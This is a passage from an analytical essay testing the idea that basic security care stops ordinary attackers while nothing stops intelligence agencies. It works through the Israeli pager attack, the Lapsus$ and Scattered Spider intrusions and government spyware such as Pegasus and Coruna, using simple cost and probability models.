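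On September 17 the pagers beeped and then exploded in homes, shops and streets across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. They killed 12 people, including two children and four healthcare workers, and wounded about 2,800, according to the Lebanese health minister, cited in the BBC's *Death toll from Hezbollah pager explosions in Lebanon rises to 12* (2024). Almost two-thirds of the wounded needed surgery on their faces, eyes or hands. The walkie-talkies exploded the next day, some of them at funerals for the first day's dead, and killed at least 25 more people. For both days, Reuters counts 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded, while The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah is still reeling* (2025) reports at least 42 dead and more than 3,500 wounded.

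Hezbollah has acknowledged that most of the people wounded by pagers were its personnel. AP's *Portraits of survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year* points out that these include politicians, religious leaders and service providers as well as fighters. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that international law prohibits booby-trapping objects that civilians use every day, and that the attack was unlawfully indiscriminate because nobody could reliably know where each device was. Israeli security officials reject this. In a story carried by PBS, they told reporters that only Hezbollah members could buy the pagers and that tests had shown the blast would hurt only the person holding one. But the tests could not determine who would be holding it. In a Reuters story on StratNews Global, a woman describes working at home when a relative's pager beeped and exploded without her touching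 it. A year later, she had had 14 operations.

### What might have found the explosive

An ordinary buyer checks the seller, the brand and the product, and perhaps opens the product to look inside. The Mossad had prepared for all of these checks. A very thorough buyer might have found that a Hong Kong company named on one of the websites was not in the city's corporate records. That would have been a reason to distrust the seller, though small resellers with sloppy websites are common, and it would not have revealed a bomb.

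Standard security equipment was not much better. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) explains that X-ray scanners distinguish materials largely by density and atomic number, and that plastic explosives resemble the plastics around them. Swabs for explosive residue fail if the explosive is well sealed and the outside is clean. The paper implies that inspectors in Lebanon had tried several of these methods, but Reuters' sources mention only the airport scanners. It describes several newer methods as promising, but none would have been easy to use on the pagers. Quantum imaging, which uses linked pairs of photons, is still mostly confined to laboratories. Neutron imaging responds to the light elements in explosives, but it often needs a nuclear reactor or a particle accelerator. Terahertz waves, which lie between infrared light and microwaves, bounce off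 metal, and Reuters' photographs show that the battery has a metal case.

The battery itself was an easier clue to check. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the space, so the battery stored much less energy than its weight implied. A technician could have measured this with simple equipment, and a laboratory that then cut the battery open under safe conditions would probably have found the sheet. The laboratory would not have needed to open all 5,000 batteries. If half of the pagers contained explosives, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 97% of the time.

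Israel evidently thought that a proper examination would expose the tampering. In Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for a scan that would take a day, and that Israel therefore attacked about three weeks early. He adds that Israel bombed a scanner that Iran had meant to send to Lebanon. Netanyahu's story flatters his own decisiveness, but according to the *New York Times* account, Israel did learn six days before the explosions that devices had gone to Iran. Earlier in 2024, an Israeli drone had killed a Hezbollah technician who suspected the walkie-talkies. In Ynetnews' *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), a former defense minister confirmed that Israel had killed a Hezbollah member who had become suspicious, destroyed testing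 equipment, and hit other targets to disguise the reason.

A good inspection was therefore possible, but it would have required destroying a few pagers and spending some time in a specialized laboratory. That is too much to expect of a normal buyer, but not of an armed group backed by a government. The work would have been far greater, though, because nobody knew beforehand to inspect the pagers. Hezbollah would have had to examine samples of every radio, phone and vehicle it bought, and to keep doing so as new deliveries arrived. One of the retired agents said that after the attack, people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners.

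### Why agencies economize

Intelligence agencies save their difficult methods for when they need them. Midnight Blizzard guessed a password in the Microsoft intrusion, though it was capable of more advanced attacks. The group had carried out the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attacking organizations through a company that supplied their software. Microsoft's researchers say that it often uses valid accounts and reserves its more advanced ways of defeating login systems for "some highly targeted cases".

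Money is one reason, but staff and secrecy probably matter more. The pager operation took years of work by engineers, people running front companies, and others who could pass as salespeople. One of the retired agents told CBS, "We can't use the pagers again." An agency loses almost nothing if a target discovers a password spray, and it can try another the next day. But if Hezbollah had opened one battery in the right way, the Mossad would have lost the pagers and probably the walkie-talkies too, which it had been listening to for nearly a decade.

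Each time an agency uses a rare method, it also risks exposing the method to defenders. If that risk is 1% per use, the chance of exposure is about 10% after 10 uses (1 − 0.99¹⁰), 63% after 100, and nearly 100% after 1,000. Someone who wants to break into thousands of routers therefore has good reason to use old flaws that are already public.

Let V be what a target is worth to the agency, k₁ the cost of the cheapest method that works on a careless target, and k₂ the cost of the cheapest one that works on a careful target. Both costs include staff time and the risk of exposure. The agency attacks a careless target if V > k₁ and a careful one only if V > k₂. If k₁ is $20,000 and k₂ is $5 million, a small supplier worth $100,000 to the agency can make itself not worth attacking by taking basic care. The agency will still attack a careful defense ministry worth $100 million, although the ministry's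 precautions raise the cost of the attack from $20,000 to $5 million.

Basic care will not protect the defense ministry from a determined agency, which will find another way in. The SVR came back after Microsoft discovered its intrusion. Microsoft (2024) reported in March that the SVR was using secrets found in the stolen email, had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems, and in February had increased some of its attacks, including password sprays, as much as tenfold. A second factor on the old test account would probably not have ended the SVR's interest in a company that tracks Russian spies and supplies software to governments. The Salt Typhoon advisory likewise predicts that the intruders will adapt as their targets fix weaknesses.

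Hezbollah is an even better example, because it had turned to pagers as a precaution. Israel was listening to its cellphones, and when the group switched, the Mossad responded by selling it pagers. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days, an effort few targets would have justified. Anyone who matters that much to a capable state should assume that if they close one route, the state will try another.

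Even then, the precaution has some value. According to the retired agents, the new pagers could not track or record anyone, so in that respect they gave Israel less information than a hacked phone would have. Forcing an agency to use a more complicated method also gives the defender more time and more chances to notice. Hezbollah came within days of discovering that the pagers were rigged, but not in time to prevent the attack.

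The reply usually fails for one target among thousands, because the agency has no particular reason to want that target and can't use its best methods on everyone on the list. Suppose it has the staff for ten difficult operations a year and 2,000 targets each worth one. It can reach only the top 0.5% of them a year. RAND makes a related distinction by grading a state's routine operations separately from its top-priority ones. In the expected-loss formula, basic care protects the other targets mainly by lowering p, the chance that the agency attacks them by any method that would work.

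Agencies can also overlook targets they should have cared about. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, observe that the intelligence system behind the pager attacks also failed to foresee Hamas's assault of October 2023, although officials had obtained the attack plan almost a year earlier. They mainly blame the government's mistaken assumptions about Hamas, so a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the failure. Still, the failure is hard to reconcile with the idea of an adversary that sees everything.

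Being unimportant does not by itself protect a target, because an attack that takes little effort is worthwhile even against a target of very little value. The Salt Typhoon intruders often exploited large numbers of routers at once. According to the advisory, they may take over a device whose owner does not interest them because it offers a path to someone who does. A small company with an outdated router can therefore become part of a Chinese intelligence operation even if it has no secrets. Installing the update will probably protect the company, since the intruders have plenty of other routers to choose from. If most owners did the same, the intruders would run short of easy routers and would have to risk using better methods on a large scale, and defenders would soon discover those methods.

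Basic care protects people much less if they share a supplier with someone important. One difficult operation can then reach all of them, so the effort per victim is small. According to the Post, most of the Hezbollah members the pagers killed or maimed worked behind the lines. Few would have been worth a ten-year operation individually, but the Mossad needed to deceive only the people who bought the pagers.

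## Teenagers and ex-partners: attackers who defeat basic care without a state

Attackers don't need an intelligence agency's resources to reach many people by deceiving a few. In 2021 and 2022, a loose group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, got into some of the world's largest companies by tricking or bribing employees, contractors and phone company staff. Lapsus$ and later groups like it had neither an agency's money nor its tools, but they got past the precautions that are supposed to stop everyone except agencies. The two-tier rule misses such groups because it assumes that no important attackers fall between ordinary criminals and spies.

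### Lapsus$

The fullest public account of Lapsus$ is *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and the Board found no evidence of ties to any state. The group used a public Telegram channel to announce its attacks to tens of thousands of followers, advertise for accomplices inside companies, and hold polls on whom to attack next. It said it wanted money. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that any victim had paid, but other experts said some had.

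Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) lists Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies Lapsus$ is accused of attacking. News reports that the Board cites add Samsung and Okta, which manages logins for many other businesses. The Board did not try to determine who carried out which attack because the same people moved between groups, so its findings describe a whole class of attackers.

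As far as the Cyber Safety Review Board could tell, none of the Lapsus$ attackers got in with a zero-day. Rob Joyce, a Board member and former head of the NSA's hacking unit, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023) that they used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques". Some bought a working password from criminals who specialize in stealing them. They also had several ways around a second login factor. They sent an employee repeated login prompts, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one, or they phoned the company's help desk, posed as an employee, and used personal details they had collected to get a new login. In a few cases they posed as the help desk and asked the employee to approve the prompt.

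Other attackers took over phone numbers. When a customer changes phones, the phone company often moves the number to a new SIM card, the chip that links a phone to its number. In a fraudulent SIM swap, the attacker has the victim's number moved to their own card and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes. Many websites also let people reset a password by text message, so an attacker who controls the number may not need the password. Lapsus$ made these swaps with the phone companies' own customer software, which it reached through hijacked employee accounts. It also offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week to make the swaps.

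These groups also got in through suppliers. In January 2022, attackers took over the computer of a support worker at an Okta contractor. This got them into Okta's internal tools, but their real targets were Okta's customers. Once inside a network, these groups looked for passwords left in spreadsheets, scripts and chat messages, the kind of mundane weakness Joyce had described in 2016. They also exploited old flaws that already had fixes.

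Some of the attacks failed. The Board found that organizations were especially resilient if their second factor was an app or a hardware token instead of a text message, or if they quickly noticed suspicious account activity. Those that followed an established response plan suffered less damage. A separate way of communicating also helped, because Lapsus$ tended to join the defenders' own channels. In one case, it took over a shared screen and deleted things while the victims watched. When Lapsus$ tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, extra protections on those accounts stopped it. These findings are weaker evidence than Google's measured block rates, because they rest largely on interviews and written answers, and some known victims declined to take part.

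### Scattered Spider

Scattered Spider is the usual name for a similar English-speaking group. In the summer of 2022, its members texted links to fake login pages to employees of hundreds of companies. The campaign led to intrusions at more than 130 organizations, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*. In September 2023, the group attacked the Las Vegas casino companies Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts. The MGM attack paralyzed parts of the city for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million, as Martin (2026) notes in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*.

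In the spring of 2025, attackers hit the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and savings, and Co-op reported £206 million in lost revenue. That July, police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) links the attacks to Scattered Spider. Members of the group received prison sentences in 2026, but for other crimes.

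One of those crimes was an attack on Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport authority. On August 31, 2024, Thalha Jubair, aged 18, and Owen Flowers, who had recently turned 17, got into its network. According to *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026), they started with partial login details of TfL employees from criminal marketplaces, then repeatedly tried to get a second login factor reset until they succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* reports that they began by deceiving the help desk.

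The two copied customers' personal data and broadcast their progress to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts. They stopped only when TfL cut off all remote access and disconnected itself from the internet, according to the sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). The judge thought their main motive was "selfish bravado". Trains and buses kept running, but 148 computer systems stopped working, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the loss and recovery costs at £29 million, and TfL says it lost another £10 million in income. The agency also says a shutdown of the transport network could have cost the economy up to £56 billion, but the judge called that figure "highly speculative".

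Repeated attempts can work better on a help desk than on a login page. Suppose an impostor has a 5% chance of persuading any one agent to reset a login. Over 20 calls, the chance of at least one success is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Locking the account after three failed requests, as a login page can, would reduce that chance to about 14%, but the help desk's agents would need to know about each other's calls.

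Jubair and Flowers were each sentenced to five and a half years in prison in July 2026. American prosecutors also accuse Jubair and others of 120 intrusions whose victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. On November 17, 2026, an American judge sentenced a Scottish member, Tyler Buchanan, to six years for conspiring to hack at least a dozen companies and steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. He was the last of five defendants in that case, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

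The National Crime Agency says that its action against Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted" Scattered Spider. The agency is judging its own work, though it cites a similar assessment from Microsoft. Arrests reduce the chance of attack, but they are rarely possible against spies, whose governments protect them. In this case they also came late. When the pair attacked TfL, Flowers was already on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies, and Jubair was under a youth court order, which according to Poireault was for offenses connected to Lapsus$.

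### Cheap methods and a chosen target

The judge described the attack on TfL as highly sophisticated, which can be consistent with Joyce's remark about low-cost techniques. An attacker can buy a stolen login and make some phone calls for little money, but still needs skill to move through a large network without being stopped. Skill doesn't put someone in an intelligence agency's tier. Jubair and Flowers had no agency's budget and no government to shield them from arrest, and they worked partly from their homes.

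These groups don't belong with the spammers either, because they choose a company, find out who works there and how it handles lost logins, and keep trying. A spammer who gets no reply moves on to someone else. Krebs called Lapsus$ "advanced persistent teenagers" in a 2022 headline, a play on "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for highly skilled attackers, often backed by states, who keep working on one target. Groups like these could fit into RAND's middle grades of attacker.

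A careful employee can't do much about this, because the attacker can call a colleague, a contractor or the help desk instead. Hackers for hire are persistent too, but they mostly attack one person's login, and that person can buy a security key. Private people are also exposed to other people's mistakes. Someone with a strong, unique password and a second factor can still lose an account because a phone company employee gave their number to a thief. Some of the people whose cryptocurrency Buchanan's group stole may have been in this position, since the group used data from the companies it hacked to find and enter their accounts.

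### The ex-partner

Mickens prescribes strong passwords against an ex-partner. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), a study of how abusive partners use technology, with 89 participants, found that most of the attacks were technically simple. The abuser is often a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in and uses a device or account through its normal screens and menus. Others install a ready-made spying app.

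These attackers have advantages that a stranger would have to work for. An abuser may have set up the victim's phone, pay for the phone plan, or share a tablet that is still logged in to the victim's email. They may know the answers to the security questions or be able to demand the password. A longer password doesn't help in these cases, and a security key may not either if it is kept where the abuser can get it. Changing the password can be dangerous if the abuser notices. Mickens's advice works better against the ex-partner he seems to have had in mind, who has moved out, shares no accounts or devices with the victim, and is trying to guess a password.

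The victims far outnumber the one user in a million whom hackers for hire target. In Tom's Guide's *How Tech Can Help Domestic Abuse Victims*, a speaker named Cox, whose organization helps victims, says that six million men and women suffer domestic violence every year, presumably in the United States. If abusers got into the accounts of only one in a hundred of them, that would still be 60,000 people. Cox compares abusers to advanced persistent threats because they know intimate details about the victim and keep trying until they succeed. The comparison exaggerates their technical skill, but it describes the victim's problem better than Mickens's figure does.

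### What counts as basic care

A defender of the two-tier rule can reply that the companies simply failed at basic care. There is much truth in this. The attackers used old flaws, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and codes sent by text message, and better practice would have stopped many of them. For example, security keys would have defeated the fake login pages. Several companies in the Cyber Safety Review Board's study made such changes after an attack. The table pairs each main method with a measure that would often stop it.

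| Method | What would often stop it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Security key | Employer, or the individual |
| Repeated login prompts | Security key, or a prompt that asks for a code shown on the login screen | Employer |
| Help desk impersonation | Checking identity by video or in person | Employer and its contractors |
| SIM swap | Ending codes by text message; stricter checks on swaps | Websites and phone companies |
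| Bribed employee | Limiting what each employee can reach; alarms for odd activity | Employer and phone companies |
| Known software flaw | Prompt updates | Whoever runs the software |

An individual can do very little of this alone, and the measures depend on each other. At £50 a person, security keys for TfL's 27,000 employees would cost £1.35 million, less than a twentieth of what the attack cost. But the keys would add little protection if someone could phone the help desk, claim to have lost theirs, and get a password that works without it.

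Strict checks at the help desk are also a burden, because nearly everyone who calls is honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an impostor, and a strict check turns away 99% of impostors and 5% of real employees. For every impostor it stops, it will turn away about 500 employees who have lost a phone or forgotten a password. A company can reduce that number by having managers vouch for their staff or by giving everyone a spare key, but somebody has to organize and maintain this, at every contractor as well.

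The Board recommends much more than good passwords. It wants organizations to stop using text messages and voice calls as a second factor, move toward logins without passwords, write security requirements into suppliers' contracts, and test a plan for responding to intrusions. It described the victims as among the "most well-resourced and well-defended companies in the world". That description is generous, because the companies left passwords in spreadsheets, but they did have large security teams and still fell short.

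If "basic care" means this whole program, it may well stop ordinary attackers, but it is no longer easy, and most people who repeat Mickens's joke don't do it. If it means the short list of precautions that people usually take from the joke, these groups defeat it. The rule's defenders can't recommend the short list and then explain away a breach by saying the victim didn't follow the whole program.

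The program is still worth its cost for many large organizations, so they would be wrong to follow the rule here. A retailer with one chance in 500 each year of losing £300 million has an expected loss of £600,000 a year. Measures that prevent half of that loss are worth £300,000 a year, even if they do nothing against the Mossad. A small shop with the same odds and £300,000 at stake could justify spending only £300 a year, which would buy security keys for a few employees but not a team to watch the network at night.

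## Spyware sold to governments: Pegasus, Coruna and Lockdown Mode

The teenagers who broke into Transport for London began with stolen login details from criminal marketplaces. Governments can buy commercial spyware, which is software for hacking phones, from private companies. It lets a state with few skilled hackers get into phones that only a handful of intelligence agencies could once have reached. Such a state has an agency's legal cover and some of its tools, but not the expertise that produced them. The spyware market therefore tests the two-tier rule's assumption that attackers stay in their tier, as well as the belief that resisting the best tools is futile.

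The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A customer who gets Pegasus onto a phone can read practically everything on it. In July 2021, newspapers around the world reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, allegedly of people NSO's customers had chosen as targets. The list included journalists and opposition politicians. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was hacked, but Amnesty International's technical investigators found traces of Pegasus on some of the phones and concluded that it could infect an iPhone 12 running the latest software at the time.

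Some of these attacks required no action from the victim. The attacker entered a phone number, and the spyware arrived through Apple's messaging app. Basic care doesn't protect against such attacks, because there is no suspicious link to avoid and they rely on zero-days.

### A dispute about price

Some security experts dismissed the news, saying that no system is perfectly secure and nobody can stop an attacker with that much money. This is the upper half of the two-tier rule, and the cryptographer Matthew Green argued against it that month in *A case against security nihilism*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering. Green conceded that phone makers will never stop every exploit, but he thought they had an easier problem to solve, which was to make exploits uneconomical to use on a mass scale.

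To take over a modern phone, an attacker usually needs an exploit chain, which is several flaws used in sequence. If investigators catch the spyware on a victim's phone, the phone's maker can fix the flaws, and the chain stops working on updated phones. Green argued that NSO could serve so many governments because the risk of losing a chain, combined with the cost of developing a new one, was low enough. He wanted Apple to raise both. It could make flaws rarer by rewriting its messaging software in safer programming languages and adding protections to its chips, and it could catch more attacks by watching for odd behavior on phones. He did not expect this to stop the richest governments. He wrote that a world in which only they could hack phones "isn't a great world", but that it would be better than one in which any autocrat could buy the ability.

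Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian (2021) discussed Green's post within days on their podcast, Security Cryptography Whatever, in the episode *NSO group, Pegasus, Zero-Days, i(OS|Message) security*. Thomas Ptacek doubted that price would deter any state. He said any plausible price for an exploit is "petty cash" even for the Seychelles, because most of an intelligence operation's budget goes on staff, travel and health insurance. A government that might otherwise need a team to follow someone around the clock can buy an exploit once and then use it at the push of a button.

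Ptacek also thought that higher exploit prices could backfire. If governments don't care what they pay, a spyware company can pass on any increase, and it earns more if it takes a percentage of each sale. He still favored anything that makes exploits more expensive, but he wasn't sure it would have the effect people expected, and he said repeatedly that this was not his field. His co-host David Adrian replied that safer software would also reduce the supply of exploits, so even if NSO earned more, it might have to choose its targets more carefully and attack fewer people.

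### The cost of one more target

A simple formula separates the two positions:

cost per target = running cost + q × R

Here R is the price of a new exploit chain, and q is the chance that attacking one more target will expose the current one. Suppose R is $5 million, a reasonable assumption since Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a technical post from its security engineers, puts the cost of such chains in the millions of dollars. The table leaves out running costs.

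| Chance of losing the chain per target (q) | Added cost per target | Added cost for 20 targets | Added cost for 1,000 targets | Chains lost over 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5 million | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | $250,000 | $5 million | $250 million | 50 |

An extra $5,000 per phone would stop hardly any government. A city police force could afford it for a drug dealer's phone, and a poor dictatorship could afford it for every journalist in its capital. It would deter a jealous husband, or a thief who expects to steal $1,000 from the average phone.

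At $250,000 per target, the police force would need $50 million to hack 200 suspects, which it couldn't afford. The dictatorship could still hack its two or three most feared opponents, but not the whole press. A rich intelligence service could easily afford the $5 million to hack 20 important targets. Ptacek is therefore right that the price won't keep a determined state out of the market, but Green may still be right that it would protect most of the people states now attack.

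Ptacek's comparison with a surveillance team helps show who would benefit. Following one person around the clock might take twelve people, who would cost about $1 million a year at $80,000 each. A government willing to spend that much on a target would still save money with spyware at $250,000, but that price is too high for a student activist it would never have paid twelve people to follow.

Adrian's point about supply adds a limit that money may not remove, because no government can buy chains that nobody has found. If a company can obtain four new chains a year and uses each until someone discovers it, it can attack about 4/q targets a year, where q is the chance that an attack on one target leads to discovery. That is 4,000 targets if q is 1 in 1,000, but only 80 if q is 1 in 20. Attacking all 50,000 numbers on the leaked list would use up about 50 chains in the first case and 2,500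 in the second.

The two factors also multiply. Doubling the price of a chain adds only $5,000 per target when discovery is unlikely, but $250,000 when one target in 20 exposes it. Apple's spending on safer software therefore deters more attacks if somebody is also looking for spyware on victims' phones. One careless customer also harms the others, because a company that sells the same chain to ten governments loses it for all ten when it is discovered. If q is high, the company has a commercial reason to turn away reckless buyers. The people who find exploits have a similar reason to care who uses them. On the podcast, Ptacek and Adrian recalled a talk in which an exploit broker explained that sellers are paid in installments, which stop when the exploit stops working.

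q differs from one target to the next. A human rights lawyer who can call Amnesty is riskier to attack than a businessman who will never have his phone examined. Ptacek also mentioned keeping the most sensitive matters off the phone, a precaution that works whatever q and R are. Some politicians can do this, but many journalists can't because their work requires them to open messages from strangers.

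### What Lockdown Mode does

In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk that turns off features in which attackers have often found flaws. Fortune (2022) reported that Apple called it "an extreme, optional level of security" for the very few users who need to worry about spyware. It blocks most message attachments and link previews. According to heise online's news report *Apple*, it also limits FaceTime calls to people the user has been in contact with in the last 30 days, blocks invitations to various Apple services, removes locations from shared photos, and stops some websites from working properly. The mode is free, though inconvenient, and anyone with a recent iPhone can turn it on.

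In March 2026, Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful attack by mercenary spyware, its term for commercial spyware, on a device in Lockdown Mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty's security lab, said that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, had more direct evidence. In April 2023 it reported that Lockdown Mode had warned some targets of a Pegasus attack while it was happening. The group had not seen that attack succeed against Lockdown Mode, but said that NSO, Pegasus's maker, might since have found a way to avoid triggering the warnings.

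MacTrast's headline goes further than this evidence does, because investigators can't count attacks that nobody notices. Suppose they discover one successful attack in 20. If spyware had beaten Lockdown Mode ten times, there would still be a 60% chance that all ten had gone unnoticed (0.95¹⁰). If it had done so 60 times, the chance would be below 5%. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against frequent failures but poor evidence against a few. Even one in 20 may be too optimistic, since spyware good enough to beat the mode may also be unusually good at hiding. Pegasus was already hard to find in 2021. Connolly and colleagues explained that the version then in use reportedly disappeared when the phone restarted, and that iPhones restrict access so tightly that investigators struggle to examine them.

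Investigators would learn more by comparing infected phones with all the phones that spyware companies' customers attacked. Suppose that 2% of targets used Lockdown Mode and that it made no difference to infection. Among 200 confirmed infections, about four phones would be expected to have it on, and the chance of finding none would be under 2%. But nobody has published what share of targets use it, and if the share is much smaller, the lack of known infections on phones with Lockdown Mode on proves little. Apple's statement also covers only commercial spyware, not tools that an agency such as the NSA builds for itself and uses on a few people.

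A newer demonstration suggests that Lockdown Mode can fail. On November 3, 2026, the security research team Calif posted a video of its jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on what software can do. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) notes that the jailbreak appeared to remain after the phone installed iOS 27.2, and that Calif had jailbroken another new iPhone on its launch day just over a week earlier.

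*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, reports that Calif had released no technical details by November 8 and that Apple had not responded. The user in the video accepts a file from the attacker, which a wary target might not do. It is unclear whether the method would work on a phone that already had iOS 27.2. MacTrast pointed out that Calif could have prepared the phone beforehand or faked the video, though Calif's record makes a fake unlikely. If the demonstration is sound, Lockdown Mode can be broken, but this does not show that a spyware company has broken it or could do so without the victim's help.

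For people at risk from spyware, Lockdown Mode is worth using even if it sometimes fails. The exiled dissident in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $50,000 a year from an intelligence agency. If Lockdown Mode prevented half of that, it would be worth $25,000 a year, which is a lot to give up for link previews and easier FaceTime calls. Most people face so little risk from spyware that the inconvenience probably outweighs the benefit.

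### Harder phones and more buyers

Lockdown Mode protects only people who turn it on. Apple's newer defense, Memory Integrity Enforcement, is always on in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, which Apple launched in 2025. Known commercial spyware exploits memory errors, flaws that let an attacker make a program read or change memory it shouldn't. These phones' chips attach a secret tag to each piece of memory and check it at every request. If a request has the wrong tag, the program crashes before the attacker can go further.

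Apple worked on this for five years and said it aimed to make spyware much more expensive to develop and maintain, which is half of Green's program. Its own hackers tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware had used against real iPhones so that they would work against the new protection. They could not rebuild any, even by substituting new flaws for the ones that no longer worked. Apple was testing its own product, and spyware companies have more time and a stronger motive than its staff did. But the complete failure suggests that R has risen for the newest phones.

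It is less clear how long the rise will last. In May 2026, Calif announced that it had defeated the same protection on a Mac. The protection had taken five years to develop, but the team found the flaws on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1, with help from an AI model. Such help may become another way for small groups to gain abilities like these. The exploit works only for someone who already has an ordinary account on the computer, so an outside attacker would have to combine it with other exploits.

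The number of government buyers has grown. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimated that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade (The Record, *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*). In April 2026 it put the number at around 100, about half of the world's states (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End*, 2026). The NCSC counts states that have acquired such tools, so the total can rise even while some stop using them or can no longer afford replacements. The total also doesn't distinguish between products of very different quality, and not every buyer can break into the latest iPhone.

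Warnings to victims are increasing too. Since 2021, Apple has notified users when it suspects that a spyware customer has attacked them. In August 2026 it alerted people in 110 countries. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) quotes John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher, who called the scale and geographic spread of the public posts about these alerts "pretty unprecedented" and assumed that many more recipients would stay silent. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) describes another round, which a security researcher first reported on October 30 and considered unrelated to the earlier one. The increase could mean that there are more attacks, or that Apple has become better at detecting them, which would raise q, the other change Green wanted.

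So far the evidence favors Ptacek on whether states will keep buying. Five years of effort by one of the world's richest companies have not stopped them. Green mainly hoped that each state would attack fewer people, and nobody has published figures that would settle whether that has happened. The NCSC has warned that the targets of tools like Pegasus now include bankers and wealthy executives as well as journalists and dissidents, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*. If attacks had become too expensive for all but the most important targets, one would expect the list of victims to get shorter. But a banker may well be worth $250,000 to somebody, so attackers could also be looking for targets who justify the cost.

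### Coruna's three users

Spyware can also spread to people its makers never meant to supply. The clearest case is Coruna, a collection of iPhone exploits that Google's threat researchers tracked through three successive users in 2025. Google's *Coruna* (March 2026) describes 23 exploits in five complete chains, which together covered iOS 13 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The code was well organized, with extensive notes in what Google judged to be native English.

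In February 2025, Google caught parts of one exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against carefully chosen people. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same tools on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial suppliers, to infect selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, thieves operating from China had put the tools on a very large number of fake financial websites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location. Their version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets, bank details and the backup phrases that let someone empty a wallet.

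Google may not have seen these users in the order in which they got the tools. The security company iVerify found Coruna independently, and SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* describes Russian state hackers as its original users, although Google had already seen the surveillance company's customer using it. Google does not know how the tools passed from one group to another, but it thinks the case points to an active market in "second hand" zero-days.

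The cost formula helps explain why the thieves could attack so widely. A spyware company with a secret $5 million chain has to worry that any target might expose it. Apple had fixed the flaws long before the thieves appeared, so they had no secret to protect and q × R was close to zero. If they paid $100,000 for the collection and infected 50,000 phones, the tools would have cost them $2 per victim. They were also more careless than a company with a valuable secret could be. In one place they put up a test version that left the exploits and their internal names readable, which is how Google learned what the collection was called.

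Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that all the flaws had been patched before Google saw Coruna exploit them. Coruna could not infect iOS 17.3, which Apple released in January 2024, so an iPhone owner who was a full year behind on updates in February 2025 would have been safe from every attack that Google observed. But other spies had used two of the same flaws as zero-days, which basic care couldn't stop, in a campaign that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. As far as Google saw, the attack reached ordinary thieves only after basic care could stop it.

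An earlier case was the WannaCry malware, which used a leaked NSA exploit to spread around the world in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. The American and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea.

Coruna also quit if it found a phone in Lockdown Mode, and Google recommends the mode to anyone who can't update. This doesn't show that the mode would have blocked Coruna, which also quit during private browsing, where there are no comparable protections. It may have been designed to avoid cautious people. Someone who uses Lockdown Mode is more likely to have a suspicious phone examined, so attacking that person increases the risk of discovery. The mode can therefore deter some attacks that it might not be able to block. That benefit lasts only while attackers have easier targets, and a state that wanted to attack a particular dissident could remove the instruction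 to quit.

### Old exploits and Russian spies

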